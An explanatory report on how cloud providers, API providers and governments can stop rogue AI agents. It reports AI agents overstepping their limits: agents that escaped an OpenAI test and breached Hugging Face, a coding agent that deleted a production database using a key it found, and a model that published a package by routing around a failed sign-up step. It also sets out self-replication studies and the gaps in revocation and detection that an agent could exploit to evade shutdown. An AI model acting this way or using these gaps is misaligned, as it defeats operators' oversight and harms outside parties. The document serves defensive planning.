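# Cloud Providers and Governments as First Responders to Rogue AI Agents

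## Rogue AI agents and who can stop them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code or calling online services. A rogue AI agent acts outside what its developer and operator authorised, whether or not anyone meant harm. Companies and governments both have ways to stop a rogue agent, but engineers, executives and lawmakers disagree about which should act first.

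Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay invoices, and at two in the morning, while the staff are asleep, the agent starts copying client files to an unfamiliar server. The company that runs the model could cut off the firm's access, and the company that rents the firm its servers could switch them off. The police or a ministry could order either company to act, once somebody had told them what was happening. The first responder is whoever first limits what the agent can do. Who can fill that role is a separate question from who should.

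Both kinds of power were used in the summer of 2026, in two cases that *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares. In June, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order concerned who might use the models, not a rogue agent. Weeks later, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shut out agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. Neither action relied on a law written for stopping AI.

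### What counts as rogue

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions it can take. The two parts often run on different companies' servers, so one company may be able to stop only one of them.

Rogue behaviour can be petty. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an agent that published an attack on a software engineer after he rejected its code. It can also be something that would be a crime if a person did it, as at Hugging Face. Some critics dislike the word "rogue" altogether. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, quoted in the Zee News article *AI goes rogue?*, says, "I refuse to believe that AI did this. OpenAI did this." In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury objects that talk of a big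 off switch distracts from companies giving agents tools and credentials they do not need. This criticism seems right about blame. Someone still has to cut off a rogue agent immediately, but they have less to revoke if the agent was given fewer credentials.

Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses a similar definition but adds that the consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", in the wording that Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Apollo Research, which studies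 dangerous behaviour in AI models, distinguishes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The bookkeeping firm's agent is plainly rogue, but if revoking a key stops it, the incident falls far short of the International AI Safety Report's definition.

The choice of definition matters more to governments than to companies. A provider can suspend a customer for breaking its terms of service without deciding whether anyone has lost control of an AI agent, but a government that wants to declare an emergency has to say what the emergency is. Somani and colleagues found that the industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

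### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent depends on five things, and usually several parties control them.

| What it needs | What for | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Producing each next step | The company that runs the model, or anyone who holds a copy of it |
| Computing power | Running the model and the harness | The company that rents out the servers, or the owner of the machines |
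| Credentials | Opening accounts and tools with keys, passwords and tokens | The services that issue them and the operator who hands them over |
| A network connection | Reaching the model and other systems | The operator, the server company or the internet provider |
| Money | Paying for model use, servers and tools | The operator, and the bank or payment firm behind the operator |

A 2026 test shows how these needs depend on one another. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a software package during a security exercise. To do so, the model needed an account at PyPI, a public library of software packages. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried to get funds for a phone number and failed. It then found a free email provider and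 completed the registration by other means, and the package ran on fifteen real systems belonging to outsiders. Each step depended on a service whose operator could have refused the model, but failing to get the paid phone number was not enough to stop it.

Perez makes the same point about the infrastructure. He lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Acting at any one of them only partially halts the agent. If the provider stops the model, instructions already sent may still be carried out. If the cloud company shuts down the harness's server, the program can start again elsewhere.

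Money gets less attention than servers do, though it limits how long an agent can last without a human backer. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent that pays its own way as

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period and the right-hand side adds up its model use, tools, rented servers, payment fees and failed attempts over the same period. An agent that falls short of this needs a sponsor, and stopping it is trivial: the sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials. An agent that meets the condition still depends on a hosting account, and closing the account disables it however much money it holds. A cryptocurrency wallet gets it past the banks, since nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the protocol, but it must still find a host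 that will take its coins.

An agent can escape this dependence by copying itself from host to host. Qu and colleagues argue that such an agent can persist once new copies appear faster than responders take them down. Responders can therefore fail to stop the agent by acting too slowly, even if all their shutdown controls work.

### Three hosting cases

Where the model runs largely settles who holds a switch.

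- **A closed model reached through an API.** The weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, stay on the servers of an API provider, a company that runs the model and sells access through keys; often this is the developer itself. The API provider can stop the agent's use of the model by revoking the key or suspending the account.
- **An open-weight model on rented servers.** Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer. The cloud provider, the company that rents out the servers, storage and networks, can stop it by suspending the customer's account.
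- **A model on hardware that its operator owns.** Only the operator can stop it directly, and everyone else has to work through the courts, the police, the internet connection or the electricity supply.

Sources disagree about how often AI runs on hardware its operator owns. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes nearly all current AI as sitting in third-party data centres, where it is simple to disconnect. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point counters that AI also runs on laptops, phones and private networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Model size explains part of the difference, since a phone can hold only a small model, but an organisation with good servers can run a much stronger one. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company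 analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. An attacker with similar machines could also run such a model, and no API provider could stop them by revoking a key.

Deployments also combine these cases. A harness on a rented server may call a closed model through an API, so one company controls the server and another controls the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to separate the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the service running the model where possible. This separation lets a responder cut the connection between the parts.

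### How long a stop takes

A switch is only as useful as the time it takes someone to reach it. The response time T is a sum of five parts:

T = detection + attribution + decision + execution + verification

Detection starts with the first misuse and ends with an alert that someone acts on. At the bookkeeping firm, that alert comes when a monitoring tool flags a sudden jump in API calls or an unusually large data transfer. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security researcher recommends watching for both signs, among others.

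Attribution means finding out which agent, model, account and operator are behind the activity. The cloud provider has to match an internet address to a server, a customer and a key. If the firm runs a dozen agents on one shared key, the key doesn't show which of them acted. Also in IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert therefore advises companies to give each agent workload its own identity.

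An engineer on night duty then has to judge whether the transfer is a theft or the month-end backup. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI has changed its internal default so that responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Execution is the act itself, such as revoking the key or switching off the server. Verification is the check that the agent has really stopped. If the bookkeeping agent sent a payment instruction a minute before the cut-off, the money may still leave the account, a problem that Gulf News raises in *AI’s kill switch*. (Gruetzemacher uses "verification" for something earlier, confirming that an incident is real. In the formula above that belongs to the decision.)

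Fast execution makes little difference to the total response time when detection is slow. Comparisons between companies and governments can therefore mislead, because they tend to focus on execution, where companies look strongest. In an invented example, detection takes three days, and attribution, decision and verification together take three hours. A provider that needs five minutes to execute finishes in about 75 hours, and a government whose order needs five hours to take effect finishes in 80. The provider executes sixty times faster but finishes only about 6 per cent sooner. If detection takes ten minutes instead, the provider finishes in three and a quarter hours and the government in a little over eight.

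Some evidence suggests that detecting rogue agents takes longer than shutting them down. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after the event, but speeding up an off switch that already works in minutes could save only minutes.

The formula needs two qualifications. First, when a government learns of a case from a company, as often happens, its detection time includes both the company's detection time and the time the company takes to report. Second, a responder can sometimes skip a step. A victim can block an intruder from its own systems without knowing who it is, as Hugging Face did, but the agent may continue elsewhere.

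### Rogue agent or criminal?

An agent that a criminal sets on a target is not rogue with respect to that criminal, because it is doing what its operator wants. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes this distinction for self-copying agents, separating those that people release on purpose from those that spread on their own initiative. The distinction is less clear when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent, because the agent is acting against its operator's wishes but a person is still directing it. Perez cites a study in which agents on a public messaging platform carried out consequential tasks for strangers as readily as for their owners.

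The right response depends on whether an agent has gone rogue or is being run by a criminal. A rogue agent's operator is usually as alarmed as anyone and may be the quickest person for responders to contact. A criminal operator will treat the call as a warning and may open a new account within the hour. Arresting the criminal ends the campaign, but an arrest does not stop an agent that nobody controls.

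At first, responders see commands and credentials, which look much the same whether a rogue agent or a criminal is behind them. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, argues that what was new in the July intrusion was the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", and not the techniques. When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, and it had reported the intrusion to the police as it would any break-in. OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. Tracing the accounts might not have identified the source sooner, since the agents had used a customer's account at the cloud platform Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report relayed by GovTech. A rule that applies only to rogue agents, or only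 to criminals, would therefore leave first responders waiting to learn whether it applies, which can take days.

### Two positions

One view holds that providers already have the tools to stop rogue agents and need only better abuse-response processes, the routines by which a provider receives reports and alerts, judges them, suspends customers and hears appeals. An ordinary agent has a sponsor and a hosting account, and whoever controls the account can easily stop it. Existing cloud controls can already limit or revoke an agent's access. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and that firms should control their own agents and keep other people's out. Past incidents modestly support this view. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that someone stopped the system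 in 241. Private institutions made 76 of those stops, compared with 58 by administrative or executive order and 41 by courts. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, so the count is a rough guide at best.

The opposing view is that only a state has the authority, reach and legitimacy to stop a dangerous system when its owner hesitates. An owner may hesitate because the system earns money, the evidence is unclear or customers will be angry. A cloud provider can close its own accounts, but it cannot force a rival to do the same, and it cannot enter a building where someone runs a model on private machines. The public also did not choose the provider's managers to decide which risks it should bear. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) quotes Congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, who wants the US government to have "clear authority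 and process to shut down rogue AI models". That would be an emergency power, meaning legal authority to act at once and have the justification reviewed afterwards. Even Anthropic, while contesting the June order, accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by statute.

DW also notes that a government order would still rely on the companies' cooperation. Perez's incidents suggest a similar weakness. Among agentic systems for which a stop was possible in principle but did not exist, the technical means were missing in 30 cases and the legal means in only 5. This gives only limited support for building switches before granting powers, because 23 of the 30 were vehicles and robots and only 6 were software agents. Perez wants companies to have a duty to maintain the means of stopping their systems, and public authorities to have the power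 to order the use of those means.

The two camps differ less than they seem to, because a company's engineer will usually revoke the key in either case. Their disagreement is over who should decide to revoke it. A state can speed up that decision when an owner refuses to act or cannot decide, but it can cause delay when an owner who would have acted anyway waits for instructions.

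## How quickly a rogue agent can do harm

How quickly someone must stop a rogue agent depends on the harm, though proposals for emergency powers and faster abuse teams often assume it has to happen within hours. An agent can delete a database before anyone has read the alert, while an agent that needs its own money and servers may take weeks to get them. The useful measure is the window, which runs from the agent's first misuse until stopping it would no longer prevent the harm. A response comes in time only if the response time T is shorter than the window. In an hour-scale scenario, serious harm occurs, or control becomes much harder to regain, within hours of the first sign.

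### Deletions and payments

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem on its own. It found a key for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, and made one API call that deleted the volume holding both the live data and the backups. By Crane's account this took nine seconds.

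No responder could have stepped in fast enough. OpenAI allows its responders 30 minutes, two hundred times as long, just to establish whether an alarm is false. Even with more time, an abuse team at Railway would have had little evidence of a problem, because the request carried a valid key. The API treated it like a command from any deployment script, according to Railway's own account of the case, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

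Prevention therefore had to come from the interface. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API, which programs use. Railway knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum about a volume deleted on April 13, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1, after the PocketOS case, that the company had extended the window to the API. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and the company now delays deleting backups too.

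The change extends the window from nine seconds to two days, which is enough for a customer whose website is down but not for one who takes three days to notice that an old archive is missing. Narrower keys would also have helped. Railway offers keys that work for only one project, but the agent found one that gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process made the broad key the easiest to create.

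Payments need the same treatment, because revoking a key does not recover money already sent. The bookkeeping firm can ask its bank to hold first payments to new recipients for a day, or have an employee confirm them. The firm will then pay some legitimate invoices late. That seems acceptable, since no first responder, public or private, can offer anything better on this timescale.

### Break-ins and stolen data

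Stealing data usually takes longer than deleting it, because the agent has to send it over a network. Suppose the bookkeeping firm holds 200 gigabytes of client files and its connection carries 100 megabits per second. Copying everything takes about four and a half hours, so an engineer who cuts the connection after one hour prevents the theft of more than three quarters of the data. Cutting the connection helps less if the agent copies the most valuable files first, since a list of passwords can be sent in under a second.

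Moving through a network also takes hours. At Hugging Face, the agents needed 13 hours to gain administrator access. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests they might have been faster against easier targets. In that study, Palisade Research gave a single instruction to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, on a server in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States, copied its model and harness there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help.

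Palisade put one easy vulnerability on each server, installed no defences and told the agent where to find its next target. The 54 minutes is therefore roughly how long copying takes when breaking in is easy. A defended network would slow the agent down or stop it, but the result is still a reason for defenders not to count on having days to react.

### Can an agent keep copies of itself running?

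METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. At the time, no one had shown a model carrying out the whole process, from breaking into a server to starting a copy that could do the same. Palisade showed this in May 2026, and its results for successive models show how fast the ability grew.

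| Model | Released | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 33% |

These rates leave out the runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting those runs lowers its rate to 15 per cent. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. An escaped agent of this kind would therefore install a weaker model than itself. But the newest models in the table date from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

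A second study, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in August, supports the same conclusion. Its test had three stages: finding a vulnerability (about 80 per cent success), exploiting it (53 per cent) and copying the model with some ready-made tools (88 per cent). Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for a full attack.

While these numbers rose, developers loosened their rules on replication. Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version downgraded it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities that can delay a release to those it only researches.

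Making a copy of an agent is easier than keeping it running, so *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades the two abilities on separate scales. RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures whether models can obtain resources, exfiltrate model weights, install copies on servers and keep them there. In 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. Models were good at using the websites that rent out servers but bad at installing copies and keeping them running. Later in 2025 the institute found that several of the abilities were improving, though only in simplified environments.

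As of December 2026, researchers still count payment, identity checks and lasting access to servers among the main barriers for self-copying agents, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report that relays TechCrunch. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, describes break-ins and breakouts as having happened and full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

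Three routes avoid some of these barriers.

The first route is through the AI companies themselves. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models. An agent there needs no credit card. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR examined this danger in February and March 2026, with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made it withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. Its finding deserves some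 weight because the evaluators had so much access, although any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

A rogue agent could also avoid paying for computing by running on household electronics. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, reports experiments that Anthropic published in October. Models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps of spreading to poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic thought they might manage it within months, but expected such agents to spread slowly. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article, adds that Anthropic's team got one model to run slowly across 15 cheap Android TV devices.

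An agent can also copy itself without copying its model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, points out that a few text files define such an agent, while the model runs elsewhere. Copying those files takes moments, so these agents could multiply far faster than Palisade's. But every copy needs access to a model, and if that model is closed, a single API provider can stop many copies by revoking their keys.

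### How fast copies could multiply

Unchecked growth follows the formula

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start, t the time that has passed and d the doubling time. As an illustration, not a forecast, take one copy and a doubling time of six hours. There are 16 copies after one day, 256 after two and 4,096 after three.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade simulator that uses measured copying times and success rates and assumes an endless supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from one copy, that implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes, roughly the time an agent needs to copy itself to one new machine. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Costs, quotas and detection would slow real growth.

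Money does surprisingly little at first. A processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for one to two dollars an hour, according to Palisade. If the illustrative population doubles in steps every six hours, the copies together run for

6 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048) = 24,570 hours

over the three days, which costs about $25,000 to $49,000. The first two days account for only $1,500 to $3,100 of that, an amount that one stolen card might cover. The fourth day alone would cost $369,000 to $737,000. An agent without a rich sponsor therefore hits the limit around the third or fourth day, unless its copies earn their own rent.

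Quotas limit an agent's spread earlier, because cloud providers commonly cap the number of processors that a new customer can rent. If the cap were eight per account, 16 copies would need two accounts and 4,096 copies would need 512, each with a means of payment and perhaps an identity check. Hacked servers come without a bill or a quota, but few machines open to the internet have suitable processors. Palisade expects that finding those that do would be the main bottleneck.

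Detection matters most because it also works against stolen servers. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, each copy produces a new one every d / ln 2 hours on average, or 8.7 hours in the illustration. If the average copy is removed sooner than that, it leaves fewer than one successor and the population shrinks. The same calculation gives 76 minutes for Palisade's simulator. If responders took half a working day to find and remove each copy, the population would shrink in the illustration but grow in the simulator.

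Palisade doubts that defenders could find copies that quickly, citing a median detection time of ten days for intrusions into companies. But that median includes intruders who took care to hide, and a self-copying agent is easier to notice because it has to transfer large files. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and argues that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new host would give the agent away. Palisade replies in effect that large model transfers are routine in organisations that work with AI. Both are probably right, but about different networks. Such a transfer would stand out at once at the bookkeeping firm, but it could pass for ordinary work in an AI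 company's data centre, where the suitable processors are.

### What planners assume

In exercises for governments, events tend to unfold more slowly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025. About fifty people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers, with a different group in each two-hour run. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

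The players asked above all for quicker attribution, because they wanted to confront China if it had attacked but wanted its help in locking down networks if a rogue agent was responsible. Every group also looked for ways to shut down only selected vehicles, robots and infrastructure, and found that the government could do little of this without the companies that make and run them. Players also asked for a response plan written in advance, backups for critical infrastructure, means of attacking the agent, and a back channel to Beijing. In one run, players realized that they might not be able to trust their own phones.

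RAND's designers chose the one-week gap, so it is not evidence that attribution takes a week, but it has been a good guess so far. Five days after Hugging Face announced the July intrusion, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

Officials can also suspect AI too soon. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the aviation outage to a router installation, while JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. If a government had ordered AI systems off within the hour, it would have shut down systems that had not caused these failures.

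*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, says the loss of control itself is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life. It proposes watching for signs such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grading the danger from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), Verma puts the turning point at level 4, where people may start to lose the ability to reverse course.

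Some writers on emergency planning expect an AI failure to spread through connected systems in minutes. They point to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. A rogue agent would usually spread more slowly, because it has to break into one system after another, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had already installed its software and let it update itself. The comparison would fit an agent that took over such an update channel, or one to which many organisations had already given broad access.

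In September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that "in 6–12 months" a more capable swarm than the one at Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was estimating when a swarm might have this ability, not how quickly the takeover would happen, though he is often read as another believer in sudden escalation. His forecast therefore supports preparing soon more than it supports any particular response time.

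The slow and fast views are compatible because the Institute for Security and Technology is describing a trend across many models and deployments, while the emergency planners are describing a single incident. Oversight can erode for a year and then fail in an afternoon. An interviewer discussing the report for the Institute borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Governments have time to pass laws and companies have time to build controls while oversight is eroding gradually, but neither can be improvised once it starts to fail quickly.

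### Where the first hours decide the outcome

Responders have only hours to act when an agent is partway through something that it cannot finish quickly and that nobody can later undo. It may be copying a large store of data, for example, or it may have broken into a network but not yet gained administrator rights. Once it has those rights, defenders have to distrust every machine and credential it could reach. Responders also have only hours when an agent starts to replicate, if it copies itself at anything like Palisade's pace. Three hops in under three hours can turn one cloud provider's case into one that involves several hosts in different countries. Attacks on vehicles or power systems may leave even less time, since 26 people die before the first meeting in RAND's scenario.

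Other scenarios begin within hours but take longer to unfold. An agent that has to earn money, open accounts and rent servers needs days or weeks to become hard to stop, and every step gives some company a chance to refuse it. In the illustration where copies double every six hours, a responder who acts after one day faces 16 copies, and one who acts after two days faces 256. The second job is much bigger but still feasible if the copies are hosted by providers who respond when contacted. A gradual loss of oversight has no decisive hour until its last stage.

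Early action is worth taking in these slower cases too, because it is much easier than acting later, but it does not have to be final. A provider can suspend an account in the first hour and spend the following days finding out who was behind it. RAND's players similarly listed measures they would not regret whoever the attacker turned out to be, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They could take these measures without waiting a week for attribution.

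## What cloud and API providers can switch off

API and cloud providers have seven main ways to limit an agent, from cancelling one access key to cutting off access to the model itself. The narrower ones affect few other people but leave more of the agent running.

| Switch | Who can use it | What stops | What keeps running | Time to take effect | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | The customer or the service that issued it | New requests with that key | The harness, other keys, tokens already issued | Seconds to over 20 minutes; issued tokens can last hours | Yes, with a new key |
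| Throttle an account | The provider | Requests above a set rate | Everything, but more slowly | Seconds to minutes* | Yes, at once |
| Suspend an account | The provider | All of the customer's use of that provider | Anything hosted elsewhere | Minutes* | Usually, though the customer loses working time |
| Isolate a machine from the network | The cloud customer or cloud provider | Traffic to and from the machine | Programs on the machine | Seconds to minutes* | Yes |
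| Save a machine's state and stop it | The cloud customer or cloud provider | Every program on the machine | Copies and keys elsewhere | Minutes, or longer for large disks* | Yes, by restarting it |
| Disable a model for all customers | The developer or API provider | All use of the model through that company | Harnesses, other models, copies of the weights | Minutes* | Yes, but often slowly |
| Lock the weights | Whoever controls the encryption key | Loading the model onto more servers | Servers that have already loaded it | Seconds, sometimes minutes | Yes, unless someone destroys the key |

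The asterisks mark rough estimates, because these times depend heavily on the provider and the size of the system.

### Keys and accounts

The natural first step is to revoke the agent's key, which an administrator at the bookkeeping firm can do without calling anyone. But the harness keeps running on its server and may try another key, as the PocketOS agent did, so responders should look for spare keys immediately.

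Throttling is useful when a provider is unsure whether an agent is rogue. A task that needs 600 calls to the model takes ten minutes at 60 calls a minute, but five hours at two calls a minute. The provider gains nearly five more hours to investigate, and the customer still has a working, though slow, service. Throttling does not stop an agent that can do its damage in one call.

Suspending the whole account also disables keys that the responders have overlooked. If an API provider does this, the firm loses all use of the model. If a cloud provider does it, the firm's website and payroll system may go down too.

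AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can restrict a key without revoking it or suspending the account. When AWS finds a customer's key exposed in public, such as in a code repository, it automatically limits what the key can do and notifies the customer. It leaves the key active because disabling it could break systems the customer depends on. Existing servers keep running, but the restrictions AWS lists stop the key from starting new ones, creating users, reading stored files or calling models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

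AWS designed this block to limit fraud with leaked keys, but it would also hinder a rogue agent that was trying to spread. It would be less useful against a destructive agent, because it doesn't stop a key that already has the rights from permanently shutting down ordinary rented servers or deleting databases in Amazon's managed database service.

### Isolating a machine or deleting it

A responder isolates a machine by changing the network rules around it to block all traffic in and out. An agent that calls its model over the internet then loses access to both the model and its targets. On AWS, however, changing the usual filter around a virtual machine can leave open connections running, so an upload in progress may continue until someone also blocks traffic for the machine's part of the network.

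Deleting the machine would also stop the agent, but it would destroy evidence needed for attribution. The harness's files and logs can show which model and account the agent used, what it did and whether it copied itself elsewhere. Some evidence, such as keys that the harness has decrypted, exists only in the machine's working memory, which an ordinary disk copy doesn't include. A careful responder therefore isolates the machine, captures its memory, copies its disks and only then stops it. Some clouds can save both the memory and the disks, but on AWS the customer must have enabled that option when starting the machine.

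Google Cloud offers responders a "deny policy", which blocks a compromised account's access to sensitive functions but leaves the account in place for investigators. Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* recommends that cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for keeping digital evidence. The provider may have the traffic records while the customer has the harness's logs, in which case neither can preserve all the evidence alone.

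Isolation is also easier to reverse than deletion. After a false alarm, the firm can reconnect an isolated machine within minutes, but it can recover a deleted one only if somebody kept a backup. An isolated harness can still erase or encrypt the data on its own disks, however. If the agent is already doing that, responders should stop the machine at once, even though they will lose the contents of its memory.

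### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model from everyone makes sense when the fault lies in the model, because other customers' agents could behave the same way. OpenAI did something similar within its own research systems after the July intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused its frontier models for every research run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. Lifting the pause took far more work than imposing it, because engineers had to review the runs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, and others needed changes first.

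A developer that also sells its model through other companies' clouds may need those companies to switch it off as well. Customers can also switch off a model for their own use. AWS, for example, lets a company's administrators block particular models or whole model families for the company's users and programs.

The last option is to lock the weights. A developer that stores them in encrypted form can disable the decryption key, so that no more servers can load the model. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, changes in Amazon's key-management service usually take effect in under a few seconds, though some take several minutes. But a server that has already loaded the model has the decrypted weights in memory and can keep using them. Locking the weights is therefore more useful for preventing restarts and new copies than for stopping a running agent, and it has no effect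 on a decrypted copy that someone has already taken elsewhere.

### Why revocation takes time

Many services give programs temporary tokens that contain an expiry time. The system checking a token reads that time without contacting the issuer, so a program can keep using its token until it expires, even after its account is cancelled.

Google Cloud's service accounts belong to programs instead of people. Google Cloud states that nobody can revoke a service account's token once the system has issued it. The token lasts up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit. Deleting the key that produced the token doesn't invalidate it, so responders have to disable or delete the account, or apply a deny policy to it. They must also wait for the token to expire before they restore the account, or the agent could start using the token again.

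Amazon's temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Programs often get them by taking on a "role", a set of permissions that several users can share. Credentials obtained this way last one hour by default, and customers can extend that to 12. Amazon's systems check a credential's current permissions at every request, so a responder can make an unexpired credential useless by removing its permissions.

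Amazon provides a button for this, "Revoke active sessions". AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button blocks everyone who took on the role before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. The 30 seconds cover sessions that begin while the new rule is still spreading. Anyone who takes on the role later is unaffected. An agent whose harness runs on a server that can request the role automatically may therefore get a new credential, so responders must also remove its right to the role.

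The button also disrupts other users, since everyone sharing the role has to sign in again and may lose unsaved work. A responder can avoid this by writing a rule that blocks only the agent's session, but has to know which session that is. A firm that has given each of its agents a separate identity can identify the session quickly.

Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. With its alternative, continuous access evaluation, the identity system notifies an application that an account is no longer valid, and the application refuses the token before it expires. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours because expiry matters less.

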